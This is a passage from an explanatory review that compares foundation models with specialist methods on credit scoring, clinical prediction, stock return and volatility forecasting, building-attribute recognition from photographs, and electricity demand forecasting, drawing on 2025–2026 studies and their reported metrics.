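A clinical benchmark published in July 2026 was less favourable to TabPFN. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN with 12 established methods on 12 tasks, such as predicting whether a cancer patient would survive for five years. TabPFN beat the best of the other methods on only two tasks. Most differences in AUROC were smaller than 0.02, and TabPFN typically took 5.5 times as long to run.

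The difference in TabPFN versions explains only part of the disagreement. Shaktah and colleagues tested TabPFN-2.5, while TabPFN-3 produced the best results on loans. But Baesens and colleagues also tested TabPFN-2.5, and it still beat CatBoost on average, by 0.757 to 0.750. The clinical data included groups of up to 139,528 patients, whereas the developers designed TabPFN-2.5 for tables of up to 50,000 rows. Shaktah and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may have hurt its performance.

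Shaktah and colleagues also used a stricter standard, comparing TabPFN with whichever of the 12 methods had done best on each task instead of a single method chosen in advance. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 default datasets but had the highest AUROC of all 33 methods on only five. A bank or hospital willing to try a dozen methods therefore has less to gain from TabPFN than one that would otherwise train a single model.

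Other clinical results are mixed. Shaktah and colleagues list 21 earlier comparisons: seven favoured TabPFN, seven favoured established methods and seven depended on the task. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* placed TabPFN and CatBoost together at the top on eight hospital datasets. *An empirical study of machine learning robustness and scalability* found that XGBoost was often the strongest or most stable model on emergency and intensive-care data, but that tabular foundation models were closing the gap.

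These comparisons may soon be out of date. In a test of 13 models on 19 datasets, Kalelioğlu (2026) ranked the newer TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM well above TabPFN-3. For now, tabular foundation models seem a good first choice for a small portfolio, but a bank with a large one would have to test both kinds of model on its own loans.

### General language models on loan data

General language models have done worse than specialist models at predicting defaults, though the published tests mostly involve weak language models. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. LightGBM, a program that builds gradient-boosted trees, was trained on 80% of the loans and reached an AUROC of 0.73 on the rest. The researchers gave three language models the same 21 facts about each loan, without labelled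 examples, and asked for the probability of repayment. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.67, Llama-3.1-8B 0.65 and Qwen-2.5-7B 0.61. Averaging Gemma's predictions with LightGBM's gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone.

The language models date from 2024 and had only seven to nine billion parameters. The 21 facts included the credit grade that LendingClub had already given each loan. This grade influenced all three models' predictions more than any other input, so part of their accuracy came from the lender's own judgement.

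In two studies from August 2026, general language models predicted less well overall than specialist models. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, gave a language model a few labelled examples of credit-card customers. It had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.79 for a random forest. At the thresholds used, however, it caught 47% of the defaulters, more than any other single model. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) asked a GPT model to play a LendingClub borrower and predict its own repayment. With this simple prompt, it predicted much less well than XGBoost.

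These results don't show how well the strongest current language models would do. A better model could probably close much of the gap on LendingClub's data, but it might not do much better than LightGBM. LightGBM reached only 0.73 after training on more than 300,000 loans, which suggests that the 21 facts don't contain much more information about who will default. AlMarri and colleagues measured only how well the models ranked borrowers, so a bank would still have to check the predicted probabilities before using them to set prices or provisions.

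### Predictions that follow a rule

A specialist model can be built so that it never makes certain absurd predictions. For example, an applicant with more missed payments should not get a lower predicted risk than an otherwise identical applicant with fewer. A monotonic constraint ensures this, whatever patterns the training data contain.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes how the usual programs for gradient-boosted trees enforce such a rule. Suppose XGBoost tests a split between borrowers with up to two missed payments and those with more. If the second group would get a lower predicted risk, the program rejects the split. It also limits the values further down the tree so that later splits can't reverse the order. Every tree then obeys the rule, and so does their sum. The rule therefore holds for every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the bank's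 tests.

AlMarri and colleagues' unconstrained LightGBM model shows why a bank might want such a constraint. They analysed it with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by changing their values and recording how the output changes. Higher interest rates raised the predicted chance of repayment. This was probably a side effect of the credit grade, which already carried most of the same information, but a bank would find it hard to defend to a customer or a supervisor. In the three language models, higher rates lowered the predicted chance of repayment, as expected, although nothing guaranteed this for every applicant.

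Koklev measured the cost of these constraints on five datasets with three programs for gradient-boosted trees.

| Dataset | Companies or loans used for training | Inputs constrained | Average relative loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
| Taiwan credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
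| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |

Constraints barely reduced performance on the two largest datasets. This held for Lending Club even though Koklev trained the models on loans up to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018. The exception was the Polish companies, where AUROC fell by 2.4% and the Brier score worsened by 12.9%. Some of the 41 rules there may have been wrong, and a constraint makes the model follow the bank's assumption even if it is false.

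TabPFN has no equivalent guarantee yet. Shaktah and colleagues note that it is less flexible than gradient-boosted trees in handling such constraints. A bank could raise the number of missed payments for thousands of test applicants and check that the predicted risk never falls, but it could not test every possible applicant. On Give Me Some Credit, choosing constrained trees over TabPFN-3 would lower AUROC only slightly, by roughly 0.6%, because TabPFN-3's AUROC was 0.4% higher than unconstrained CatBoost's and the constraints lowered CatBoost's by another 0.2%. On a small portfolio, AUROC could fall by several per cent.

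### Reasons for refusing a loan

Regulation B also requires American lenders to explain refusals. According to the summary in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), the lender must give an applicant specific reasons, or explain the right to ask for them, and the reasons must relate to factors it actually considered or scored.

Explaining a rejection is simple with a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each characteristic. The lender can list the characteristics on which the applicant lost the most points. With gradient-boosted trees, the lender has to compare the applicant with people who passed and use a method like SHAP to divide the difference in scores among the inputs.

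The answer then depends on which applicants the lender chooses for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov describe a simulated applicant who recently had a serious missed payment and is using 53% of the available credit. When the lender compares this applicant with a broad group who only just passed, the missed payment is the main reason for refusal. The main reason becomes heavy borrowing if the comparison group is applicants who passed despite similar payment problems, who use only 27% of their credit on average. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, so even a specialist model doesn't supply a single correct reason, and the lender needs a consistent rule for choosing the comparison group.

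The same explanation methods work on TabPFN, but its predictions also depend on the past borrowers in its context. Baesens and colleagues list as an open question whether its explanations stay stable when that context changes. Retraining a tree-based model can also change its explanations, and a bank could keep TabPFN's context fixed between reviews. TabPFN's main disadvantage here is that researchers have tested it less.

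A general language model's written explanation may not match what drove its prediction. In Gemma's written explanation, a high ratio of debt to income made repayment less likely, but AlMarri and colleagues' SHAP analysis found that high ratios raised the model's predicted chance of repayment. The analysis also required a lot of computation, with about 440 calls to the model for each applicant.

Language models are also poor at guessing why another model rated a loan as risky or safe. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 500 loans. The language models received each loan's details and the risk predicted by a separate credit model, and were asked which four of the 24 inputs had mattered most to that prediction. Without examples, they named between 6% and 23% of the correct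 inputs, compared with 17% for picking four at random. Two worked examples raised the best score to 52%. Their answers probably reflected general ideas about credit, which would not meet a requirement to state the factors that the credit model actually scored.

When Geng and colleagues gave the language models the correct ranking of inputs and asked them to reproduce it, only one of 3,000 answers contained an error. It described a delinquency count as covering two months instead of two years. A bank could therefore use a language model to write its refusal letters, as long as the bank calculates the reasons from the scoring model and checks that each letter states them correctly.

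## Forecasting stock returns and volatility

A bank's loan records form a table, but much of its other risk lies in the shares, currencies and commodities it owns, whose prices form sequences. The two forecasts that matter are of an asset's return, which is the percentage change in its price, and its volatility, which is the typical size of those changes in either direction. A fund that forecasts returns badly buys the wrong shares. If it underestimates volatility, it holds too much of a risky asset.

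### How a time-series foundation model works

A time-series foundation model continues a sequence of numbers much as a language model continues a text. Amazon's Chronos works most like a language model. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang describe its steps in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025). Suppose a share's last four daily returns were +1%, −2%, +0.5% and −0.5%.

1. Chronos divides each return by their average size, ignoring the signs. The average here is 1%, so the numbers become 1, −2, 0.5 and −0.5. This puts all series on a similar scale.
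2. It sorts each number into one of a fixed set of narrow ranges, or bins. The bins play the role of words.
3. A transformer gives every bin a probability of containing the next number.
4. The program draws a bin at random according to these probabilities and converts its centre back into a return. A bin centred on 0.3 becomes +0.3%.
5. It repeats the draw, in this study 20 times, and the average is the forecast.

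In pretraining, the developers show the network many series from fields such as weather and retail, and adjust its weights to give more probability to the bin that came next. Google's TimesFM instead cuts the series into blocks of 32 values and outputs the next values directly, without bins.

Chen and Wang (2026) explain in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that the trained model needs only the history of a new series to forecast it zero-shot. This history serves the same purpose as the labelled rows given to a tabular foundation model, because each value acts as the label for the values before it.

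Zero-shot forecasting works well when patterns repeat, as they do in electricity demand. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found that zero-shot foundation models matched or beat traditional methods outside finance, with the largest gains on seasonal series.

### Why returns are harder to forecast than volatility

Stock returns have few repeating patterns because investors trade on any they find. If investors all knew that a share would rise by 2% tomorrow, they would buy it today and push the price up. The remaining movement is close to noise, and the better models in Rahimikia and colleagues' study predicted the direction of the next day's return correctly only about 51% of the time.

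Volatility is much easier to forecast than returns, because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) measures a day's volatility as the square root of its realised variance, which is the sum of its squared five-minute returns. Across 40 American stocks, the average correlation between one day's variance and the next day's was 0.60. Volatility is also always positive and tends to return to a normal level, so it resembles the series in the foundation models' pretraining data more than returns do. A standard formula with three inputs accounts for about half the variation in the next day's volatility.

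### Three ways to train on stock returns

The November 2026 version of the study by Rahimikia and colleagues covers 34 years of daily returns from 94 countries and regions. The researchers used Chronos and TimesFM zero-shot with the public weights, fine-tuned on financial returns, and trained from scratch on financial returns alone. The main test covers American stocks from 2001 to 2023. Each forecast uses only the stock's own returns over a window of 5, 21, 252 or 512 trading days.

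The first measure is the out-of-sample R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a forecast of zero for every stock:

R² = 1 − Σ (actual return − forecast)² / Σ (actual return)²

Out-of-sample R² compares a model's squared errors with those of a forecast of zero, using returns from after the training period. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one only as accurate as the zero forecast scores 0%. If a share rises by 2% and the model predicts a fall of 1%, the squared error is 9, compared with 4 for the zero forecast, so R² is 1 − 9/4, or −125%.

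For the second measure, the researchers ranked all the stocks each day by forecast return. Their imaginary portfolio buys the top tenth and sells short the bottom tenth, which means selling borrowed shares in order to profit if they fall. The Sharpe ratio is the portfolio's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, here scaled to a year:

Sharpe ratio = √252 × (average daily return / standard deviation of daily returns)

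CatBoost, the specialist model that also did well on loans, earned 47% a year with a standard deviation of 7.35%, so its Sharpe ratio was 6.39. The table gives results for the 512-day window, and its last column weights companies by size instead of equally.

| Model | R² | Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03% | 6.39 | 0.32 |
| Chronos, zero-shot | −1.37% | 2.92 | 0.29 |
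| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89% | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Chronos, from scratch | −0.59% | 5.42 | 1.04 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | −2.80% | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| TimesFM, from scratch | −14.75% | 3.61 | 0.51 |

The zero-shot models did much worse with short windows. Given five days of returns, Chronos had a Sharpe ratio of −3.99, so its rankings were informative but reversed. Rahimikia and colleagues think it extended recent rises and falls, which helps with many other series but lost money here because daily returns tend to reverse.

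### Training data and model type

Training Chronos from scratch on financial returns raised its Sharpe ratio from 2.92 to 5.42. Both versions have the same basic design, and the one trained from scratch has only 46 million parameters, compared with 710 million for the other. The model's design and size are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, and the most likely explanation is the training data.

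Toto, a foundation model pretrained on measurements from computer systems, reached 6.10 zero-shot, close to CatBoost. Pretraining on general data can evidently produce a useful ranking of stocks, but an investor would have had no obvious reason to pick Toto beforehand. Toto's R² was −111%, so the sizes of its forecasts were useless even though their order was good. MedJev similarly produced a good ranking but poor probabilities when predicting hospital deaths.

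It is also unclear why fine-tuning did so poorly. It used the same kind of financial returns as training from scratch, yet the Sharpe ratio of fine-tuned Chronos never exceeded 0.07 at any window. General pretraining may be a bad starting point for predicting returns. But Rahimikia and colleagues fine-tuned the large version of Chronos with the developers' recommended settings unchanged, so a better setup might have worked.

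They then trained from scratch on larger datasets. Going from 131 million American returns to 445 million worldwide lowered TimesFM's Sharpe ratio from 3.61 to 3.30. Adding monthly company figures, such as profitability, brought the total to 1.7 billion values and raised the ratio to 7.62. Using worldwide returns also lowered CatBoost's ratio, from 6.39 to 4.67.

The company figures may have helped mainly by adding variety, since TimesFM still reached 7.07 when the researchers replaced them with the same quantity of artificial curves. Combining a core of financial returns with a large, varied supplement seems to have worked, whether or not the supplement concerned finance.

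The enlarged TimesFM's lead over CatBoost, 7.62 to 6.39, is less secure than it looks. CatBoost reached 6.72 at two shorter windows, and 7.62 is the best result among many combinations of model, data and window. Outside America, the same TimesFM model narrowly beat CatBoost in India (6.39 to 6.16) and narrowly lost to it in Germany (5.77 to 5.90).

*FinCast* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes a foundation model trained only on financial series, with more than 20 billion data points, and reports average errors 20% and 23% lower than earlier methods. But smaller errors don't guarantee better stock picks. When Rahimikia and colleagues lengthened TimesFM's blocks from 32 values to 128, R² rose by 45 percentage points but the Sharpe ratio fell by 3.66.

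### Trading costs

None of these portfolios shows that an investor could have made money. The Sharpe ratios exclude trading costs, and they come mostly from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade and hard to borrow. CatBoost's ratio was 12.69 among the smallest quarter of companies and 0.16 among the largest.

Rahimikia and colleagues repeated the calculation with a daily charge on every position. A charge of 40 basis points (0.4%) a day adds up to about 101% a year, while the best TimesFM portfolio earned about 50%. At that cost, every specification they report had a negative Sharpe ratio. At 20 basis points, CatBoost had a Sharpe ratio of −0.47, and the TimesFM trained with artificial curves barely broke even at 0.06.

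The charge is harsh because it applies even to shares the portfolio already held the day before, and a real fund would trade less often. But all the models performed worse towards 2023, so the averages probably overstate what any of them would earn now. The ratios are useful for comparing how well the models rank stocks, but of little use for estimating achievable profits.

### Nine foundation models against a simple formula

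In the November 2026 version of his study, Brini tested foundation models on the easier problem of volatility. He compared nine of them, all zero-shot, with eight econometric models on 40 American stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The usual benchmark is the heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, a weighted sum of recent volatility:

forecast for tomorrow = β₀ + β₁ × today's volatility + β₂ × average over 5 days + β₃ × average over 22 days

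Suppose the weights on daily, weekly and monthly volatility are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and β₀ is 0.1%. If volatility jumps to 3% today after averaging 2% over the week and 1% over the month, the forecast is 2.1%, which retains only part of the jump. Log-HAR applies the same formula to the logarithm of volatility, which keeps every forecast positive. Brini refitted both models each day on the asset's latest 1,000 days.

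He judged the forecasts mainly by quasi-likelihood loss (QLIKE), which depends on the ratio of the actual variance V to the forecast F:

QLIKE = V/F − log(V/F) − 1

A perfect forecast scores 0. A forecast of half the actual variance scores 0.31, while a forecast of double scores 0.19. The gap widens with larger errors, to 1.61 for a forecast of a quarter of the actual variance and 0.64 for one of four times as much. Low forecasts score worse because the ratio of actual to forecast variance grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero, whereas for high forecasts only the logarithm grows. This asymmetry suits risk management, since a fund that sets its holdings by forecast volatility will take too much risk when the forecast is too low.

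The table gives each model's loss divided by Log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets. Values below 1 are better than Log-HAR.

| Model | One day ahead | One week | One month |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Toto | 1.169 | 1.241 | 1.132 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
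| XGBoost | 1.171 | 1.367 | 1.274 |
| Average of TTM and Log-HAR | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.982 |

Six of the nine foundation models never beat Log-HAR at any horizon. Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), the smallest model, with under a million parameters, was the only one to beat it at all three, by narrow margins. The foundation models differed from one another far more than the best of them differed from Log-HAR. Toto, which was very good at ranking returns, came eighth of the nine in forecasting volatility at the two shorter horizons.

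Specialization alone did not guarantee good forecasts. XGBoost and two kinds of neural network, trained on 1,000 days of a single asset, all forecast volatility less accurately than Log-HAR. Log-HAR is a formula with only four numbers to estimate, and its design reflects the fact that volatility fades slowly. With so little data, those features helped more than flexibility did.

TTM had an advantage mostly because every model's variance forecasts were too low on average, and TTM's were among the highest. After Brini rescaled each model's forecasts using its own past errors, TTM no longer beat Log-HAR at forecasting one day or one week ahead. TTM's original advantage was worth about two basis points of an investor's wealth a year before trading costs.

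Recalibration was less reliable here than with large hospital samples. For forecasts one day ahead, a two-parameter correction brought TimesFM 2.5 and several other models to roughly TTM's accuracy. For forecasts one month ahead, the same kind of correction made every model worse and raised Log-HAR's loss by about half. Month-long forecasts made on consecutive days cover mostly the same period, so even years of data contain few independent errors from which to estimate the correction.

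### Whether the models had seen the future

Contamination is a particular risk with market data, as Meyer and colleagues' share-index example showed. A model released in 2024 may have trained on data from the years used to test it.

Rahimikia and colleagues avoided this by training a new model from random weights for each of the 23 test years, using only data from before that year. To forecast 2009, for example, they used data up to the end of 2008. Their experiments with foundation models took about 50,000 hours of graphics processor time, much of it for this repeated training.

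Contamination would most likely have helped the public models, so it probably doesn't explain why zero-shot Chronos lost to the version trained from scratch. It could have contributed to Toto's 6.10. Training only on data available at the time still leaves some hindsight, because the researchers chose which model sizes to highlight based on results in the test years, and no investor in 2001 could have used a design published in 2024.

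Brini could not retrain nine models for every year, so he used a less demanding check. A model can't have trained on data recorded after its developers last changed the file containing its weights. He compared accuracy before and after that date, using four econometric models to allow for changes in the market. None of the 27 tests showed a significant change. But for TimesFM 2.5, only 83 trading days followed the date, too few to detect a small effect.

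TTM is unlikely to have memorised the data, because it is so small and the known public datasets don't include realised volatility. Still, its loss relative to Log-HAR rose from 0.980 before the date to 1.005 in the 250 trading days after it for forecasts one day ahead, and from 0.983 to 1.030 for forecasts one month ahead. Chance could easily account for changes of this size, but there is no clear evidence that TTM beats Log-HAR on data it certainly had not seen.

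### Averaging a specialist and a foundation model

The simple average of TTM and Log-HAR matched or beat the better of the two on average at every horizon. One day ahead, it was significantly more accurate than Log-HAR on 35 of the 50 assets, but significantly more accurate than TTM on at most 12. Averaging helps because forecasters don't have to know which model will do better. When Brini divided the test period into blocks of about six months, the leading model changed about seven times per asset.

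Averaging helps when two models are about equally accurate and their errors differ. Let k be the larger typical error divided by the smaller, and ρ the correlation between the errors. Under squared error, the average beats the better model if

ρ < (3 − k²) / (2k)

For one-day-ahead forecasts, the ratio of TTM's and Log-HAR's typical errors, k, was about 1.01, so an equal-weight average would beat the better model only if the correlation between their errors was below a limit near 0.985. The actual correlation was 0.973, so averaging could still help slightly, even though the errors were very similar. If one model's errors were 20% larger than the other's, the limit would drop to 0.65. Such a gap in accuracy may explain why averaging failed on LendingClub's loans, where AlMarri and colleagues combined LightGBM with a clearly weaker language model, although they measured ranking instead of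 squared error.

### Large losses in a crisis

For a bank, average accuracy matters less than whether its risk estimates stay accurate in a crash. Banks often use Value-at-Risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days, such as 5%. A day with a larger loss is called a breach. Too many breaches mean the bank underestimated its risk, and too few mean it set aside more capital than it needed.

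A model's breach rate, or how often losses exceed its forecast, can look good overall even if the model fails at the worst time. In *Reliability-Aware ETF Tail-Risk Monitoring* (2026), a version of GARCH, a family of formulas that raise the volatility forecast after large price moves, had a breach rate of 5.31% against a target of 5%. The study's own model was further from the target at 5.80%, but GARCH became less reliable under stress. Falling back to more cautious estimates lowered the rate for the study's model to 4.35%, which was safer but still failed the Kupiec test, which checks whether the breach rate matches its target.

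The form of a model's output can matter as much as its design. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) gave several models an output that describes the next return as a blend of bell curves. With this output, the neural network N-BEATS passed the Kupiec test in all five splits of the data, while GARCH passed in three. TimesNet, another network with the same output, overstated risk so much that a bank using it would have to hold $14.02 of capital per $100 invested, compared with $9.36 for N-BEATS.

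Crises are too short to rank the models with much confidence because, as the subtitle of *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) puts it, "the number of exceedances is the sample size". In *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026), a model that uses the shape of each day's price curve had two breaches in 50 days of the COVID-19 crash, and the GARCH models did slightly better. A 1% target implies an average of half a breach in 50 days. Even a model with a true breach rate of 4% would have about a 13% chance of no breaches in that time, if breaches were independent.

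These results are for specialist models, and the two large studies of foundation models don't provide equivalent ones. Brini scored only single-number forecasts of volatility, and Rahimikia and colleagues leave the risk of extreme losses to future research. Brini reports that TTM's one-day advantage over Log-HAR came from calm periods. After days of high volatility, TTM alone did no better than Log-HAR, but the average of the two models' forecasts still outperformed it.

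## Assessing buildings, machines and electricity demand

Photographs of buildings are common on the internet, often with captions, so they are closer to a foundation model's pretraining data than daily stock returns are. Engineers need each building's height, age, wall material and roof to estimate what a flood or hurricane would do to a town. Property records often lack these details or give outdated ones, so several groups have trained specialist models to extract them from street and aerial photographs.

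### Reading buildings from photographs

*Generalist vs. Specialist Vision Models for Building Attributes* (Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa, 2026) compared four of these specialists with ten general language models that accept images, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The general models answered written questions zero-shot, and the specialists ran as their developers had released them. The photographs show buildings in London, Scotland, seven cities in the OpenFACADES dataset, and Gainesville, Florida.

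The scores are macro-F1. For each possible answer, such as "brick", F1 combines precision (the share of the model's "brick" answers that are right) with recall (the share of brick buildings it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average over the possible answers, so a rare material counts as much as a common one.

| Task | Photographs | Best general model | Best specialist | Always the commonest answer |
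|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floors, London | 121 | 93% | 89% | 9% |
| Walls, London | 160 | 93% | 90% | 18% |
| Walls, Scotland | 107 | 93% | 94% | 18% |
| Roof shape (three types), seven cities | 81 | 78% | 64% | 25% |
| Roof material, seven cities | 81 | 81% | 48% | 12% |
| Floors, Florida | 134 | 95% | 91% | 46% |
| Walls, Florida | 133 | 77% | 64% | 16% |
| Roof material, Florida | 139 | 54% | 15% | 21% |
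| Construction period, Florida | 169 | 52% | 24% | 12% |

The researchers made 22 comparisons between a specialist and whichever general model scored highest on the same photographs. The specialist was clearly behind in 15 and never clearly ahead, where "clearly" means that one model stayed ahead in at least 97% of random resamples of the photographs. Choosing the best of ten general models after seeing the scores slightly favors the general models. But no model clearly beat Claude on any task, so a planner who had picked Claude in advance would have done about as well.

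Some of the seven ties are weak evidence that the specialists matched the general models. BRAILS++, a specialist trained on American images, scored 14 points below Gemini on roof shape, which counts as a tie only because there were few photographs. BMAT was the only specialist to outscore every general model. It did so on Scottish walls, and the result depends on four photographs of glass buildings. The ties on floors are more convincing because the OpenFACADES specialist scored about 90% in both London and Florida.

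RoofNet, which identifies roof materials from overhead images, scored 48.2% in the seven cities and 15.3% in Florida, where always answering "asphalt shingle" would have scored 21%. Its training data included satellite images of Florida, so an unfamiliar region can't fully explain the low score. Similarly, BMAT tied with the best general model on Google Street View images of London but fell clearly behind on crowd-sourced photographs from the seven cities, even though its training data included several of those cities. A change of camera or image provider may matter as much as a change of place, though the labels also differed between these datasets.

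Three of the four specialists are fine-tuned versions of small general models, and fine-tuning seems to have helped these models considerably, though the large commercial models were still better. BMAT, which started from a Qwen model with seven billion parameters, scored two to three points above a newer, untuned Qwen model of similar size on three of the four wall tests. The OpenFACADES specialist, with two billion parameters, scored 89% on London floors, compared with 67% for the smallest general model in the study. Fine-tuning on local buildings might have narrowed the gap with the large commercial models, but the study didn't test this.

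A general model could win the comparison and still not be good enough to use. Claude had the best score for dating Florida houses, 51.9%, but put about a quarter of them in the wrong period. The researchers then regrouped the same answers into two periods, before 2002 and from 2002 on, because Florida's building code took effect that year. Claude's score rose to 94.7%, but only ten of the 169 houses were in the newer group, so one more mistake would have lowered it noticeably. Both specialist models scored 48% with two periods, the same as answering "before 2002" for every house.

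The wording of the question also affected the results. Claude scored 42% on roof material in the seven cities when it was given a street photograph and a general question about the building. Its score rose to 56% when the question asked only about the roof, defined the materials and no longer allowed "not visible" as an answer. Adding an aerial photograph raised it to 81%. Evaluating a general model for this work therefore requires testing the prompt as well as the model.

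Claude and Gemini counted poorly. On a separate set of 114 façades, they counted doors no better than a program that always answered "one". SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever object the user names, was clearly better at doors. It also had the smallest average error for windows, 8.1 per façade, compared with 10.0 for Claude. Like the tabular foundation models, SAM 3 has broad training but a narrow output.

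### Errors in the answer key

A county record describes a building as it is today, but the photograph may be ten years old. Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa used building permits to look for changes made after the photograph was taken. For street photographs taken mostly in 2014–2016, they rejected 80 of the 154 roof-material records, usually because the owner had later obtained a permit for a new roof. Claude's answers still matched 79% of the rejected records, so many owners had probably replaced the roof with the same material.

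The researchers compared the county's floor count for each house with an estimate from LiDAR, which measures height with lasers from an aircraft, and kept only the houses where the two agreed. Without this requirement, the scores of the three models they checked fell by six to seven points.

Most of the 35 houses that returned to the sample had no usable LiDAR measurement. The county's figure for them may have been right, and they may have been harder to judge from a photograph, so those points can't be attributed to correcting bad labels. The order of the models hardly changed, so the comparison between general and specialist models still holds. But a town that applied Claude to every house should expect a floor score closer to 90% than to the 95% in the table.

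### Disagreement between models as a warning

A town using these models also needs to know which answers to check by hand. Noorani and Saldaña Ochoa compared Claude's answers with Gemini's. On Florida roof materials, Claude was right about 85% of the time when the two agreed and 40% when they disagreed. Disagreement helps identify answers to check because separately developed models don't always make the same mistakes. Both get easy photographs right but often give different answers on difficult ones.

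The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many errors this signal would catch. The two models disagreed on about 15 of the 139 Florida roofs. Claude was wrong on about nine of those, and on about 19 of the roofs where the models agreed. Reviewing only the photographs on which they disagreed, 11% of the total, would catch about a third of Claude's errors, three times as many as a random check of the same size. For construction period, reviewing the 29% of houses on which they disagreed would catch about half.

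The method can't reveal errors that the two models share, and most of the errors on Florida roofs were shared. The researchers also did this analysis after seeing the results. Nobody has tested whether a reviewer looking at the same photographs would correct the flagged answers.

The most popular answer among all ten general models scored below Claude alone on all 11 tasks tested, by up to 20 points. Five of the ten were versions of Google's Gemma, which may share mistakes, and several others were much weaker than Claude. Averaging volatility forecasts had worked because the two models being averaged were about equally accurate.

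### Forecasting electricity demand

Grid operators decide a day ahead which power stations to run, so a forecast that is too low can leave them short of supply. Demand follows daily and weekly cycles, which suits time-series foundation models. Xu and colleagues found that simple trained models matched or beat the foundation models of 2024 on time series, but newer foundation models do better.

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) tested six foundation models on 54 energy series, from national demand to single wind farms. It measured error as the root-mean-square error divided by the average size of the series, so 0.05 means a miss of roughly 5%. Chronos-2, used zero-shot with weather forecasts as extra inputs, had a median error of 0.472. XGBoost had 0.611, even though it was trained on each series' full history. For the electricity use of countries and companies, the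 errors were 0.038 and 0.063. For households, where one family's habits matter more, Chronos-2 and the better of two XGBoost versions were nearly tied.

Obermeier and colleagues tuned XGBoost with 250 trials but used at most 5,000 time steps, or about 52 days of quarter-hourly data. A utility's own forecasters might do better. Contamination probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers found none of their datasets in the models' published pretraining data.

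An earlier comparison on the Texas grid seems to contradict this. Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, found that five older foundation models, used zero-shot, had average errors of 7.8% to 12.3% of peak demand, compared with 3.1% to 3.8% for networks trained on a year of local data.

Much of the disagreement may come from how much history the models received. Za'ter and Hodge gave them at most about two days of past demand, which is too little to show how a Sunday differs from a Monday. In Obermeier and colleagues' tests, errors kept falling until the models had about three weeks of history.

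Pretraining did help in Texas after fine-tuning. TimesFM's error fell to 2.8%, the lowest of any model. With a fifth of the training data, its error was 5.1%, compared with 6.4% for the best network trained from scratch. In zones absent from the training data, the best foundation model had an error of 3.0% and the best network trained from scratch 3.7%. On a score that also accounts for calibration, the best models of each kind did almost equally well.

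Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, came closest to testing abnormal conditions. They forecast demand for three North American grids and added random errors to the next day's weather and other inputs. The table gives the average percentage error for California. TimesNet was the best of the four networks they trained from scratch.

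| Information about the next day | Chronos-2, zero-shot | Chronos-2, fine-tuned | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Exact | 2.47 | 2.13 | 2.40 |
| With moderate errors | 3.25 | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| With errors five times as large | 5.65 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

Kaljevic and colleagues conclude that TimesNet copes better with unreliable inputs, and the zero-shot comparison supports this. But against the fine-tuned Chronos-2, TimesNet's lead under the largest errors was tiny in California, small on one of the other grids, and wide only in New England, at 5.2% to 7.3%.

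The first row of the table suggests that, with the largest errors in the next day's inputs, fine-tuned Chronos-2 would have done best on all three grids by ignoring those inputs. In California, its error was 2.55% without them, compared with 3.72% for TimesNet with them. To use this option, an operator would have to know in advance that the weather forecast was bad.

None of these three studies reports errors separately for days of extreme demand, and an average can hide them. If a model misses by 2.5% on 360 days of the year and by 10% on the five hottest, its average error is 2.6%, almost the same as that of a model that misses by 2.5% every day. The noise in Kaljevic and colleagues' test is also random from hour to hour, whereas a real forecast that underestimates a heatwave may be wrong in the same direction all day.

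### Fine-tuning on small datasets

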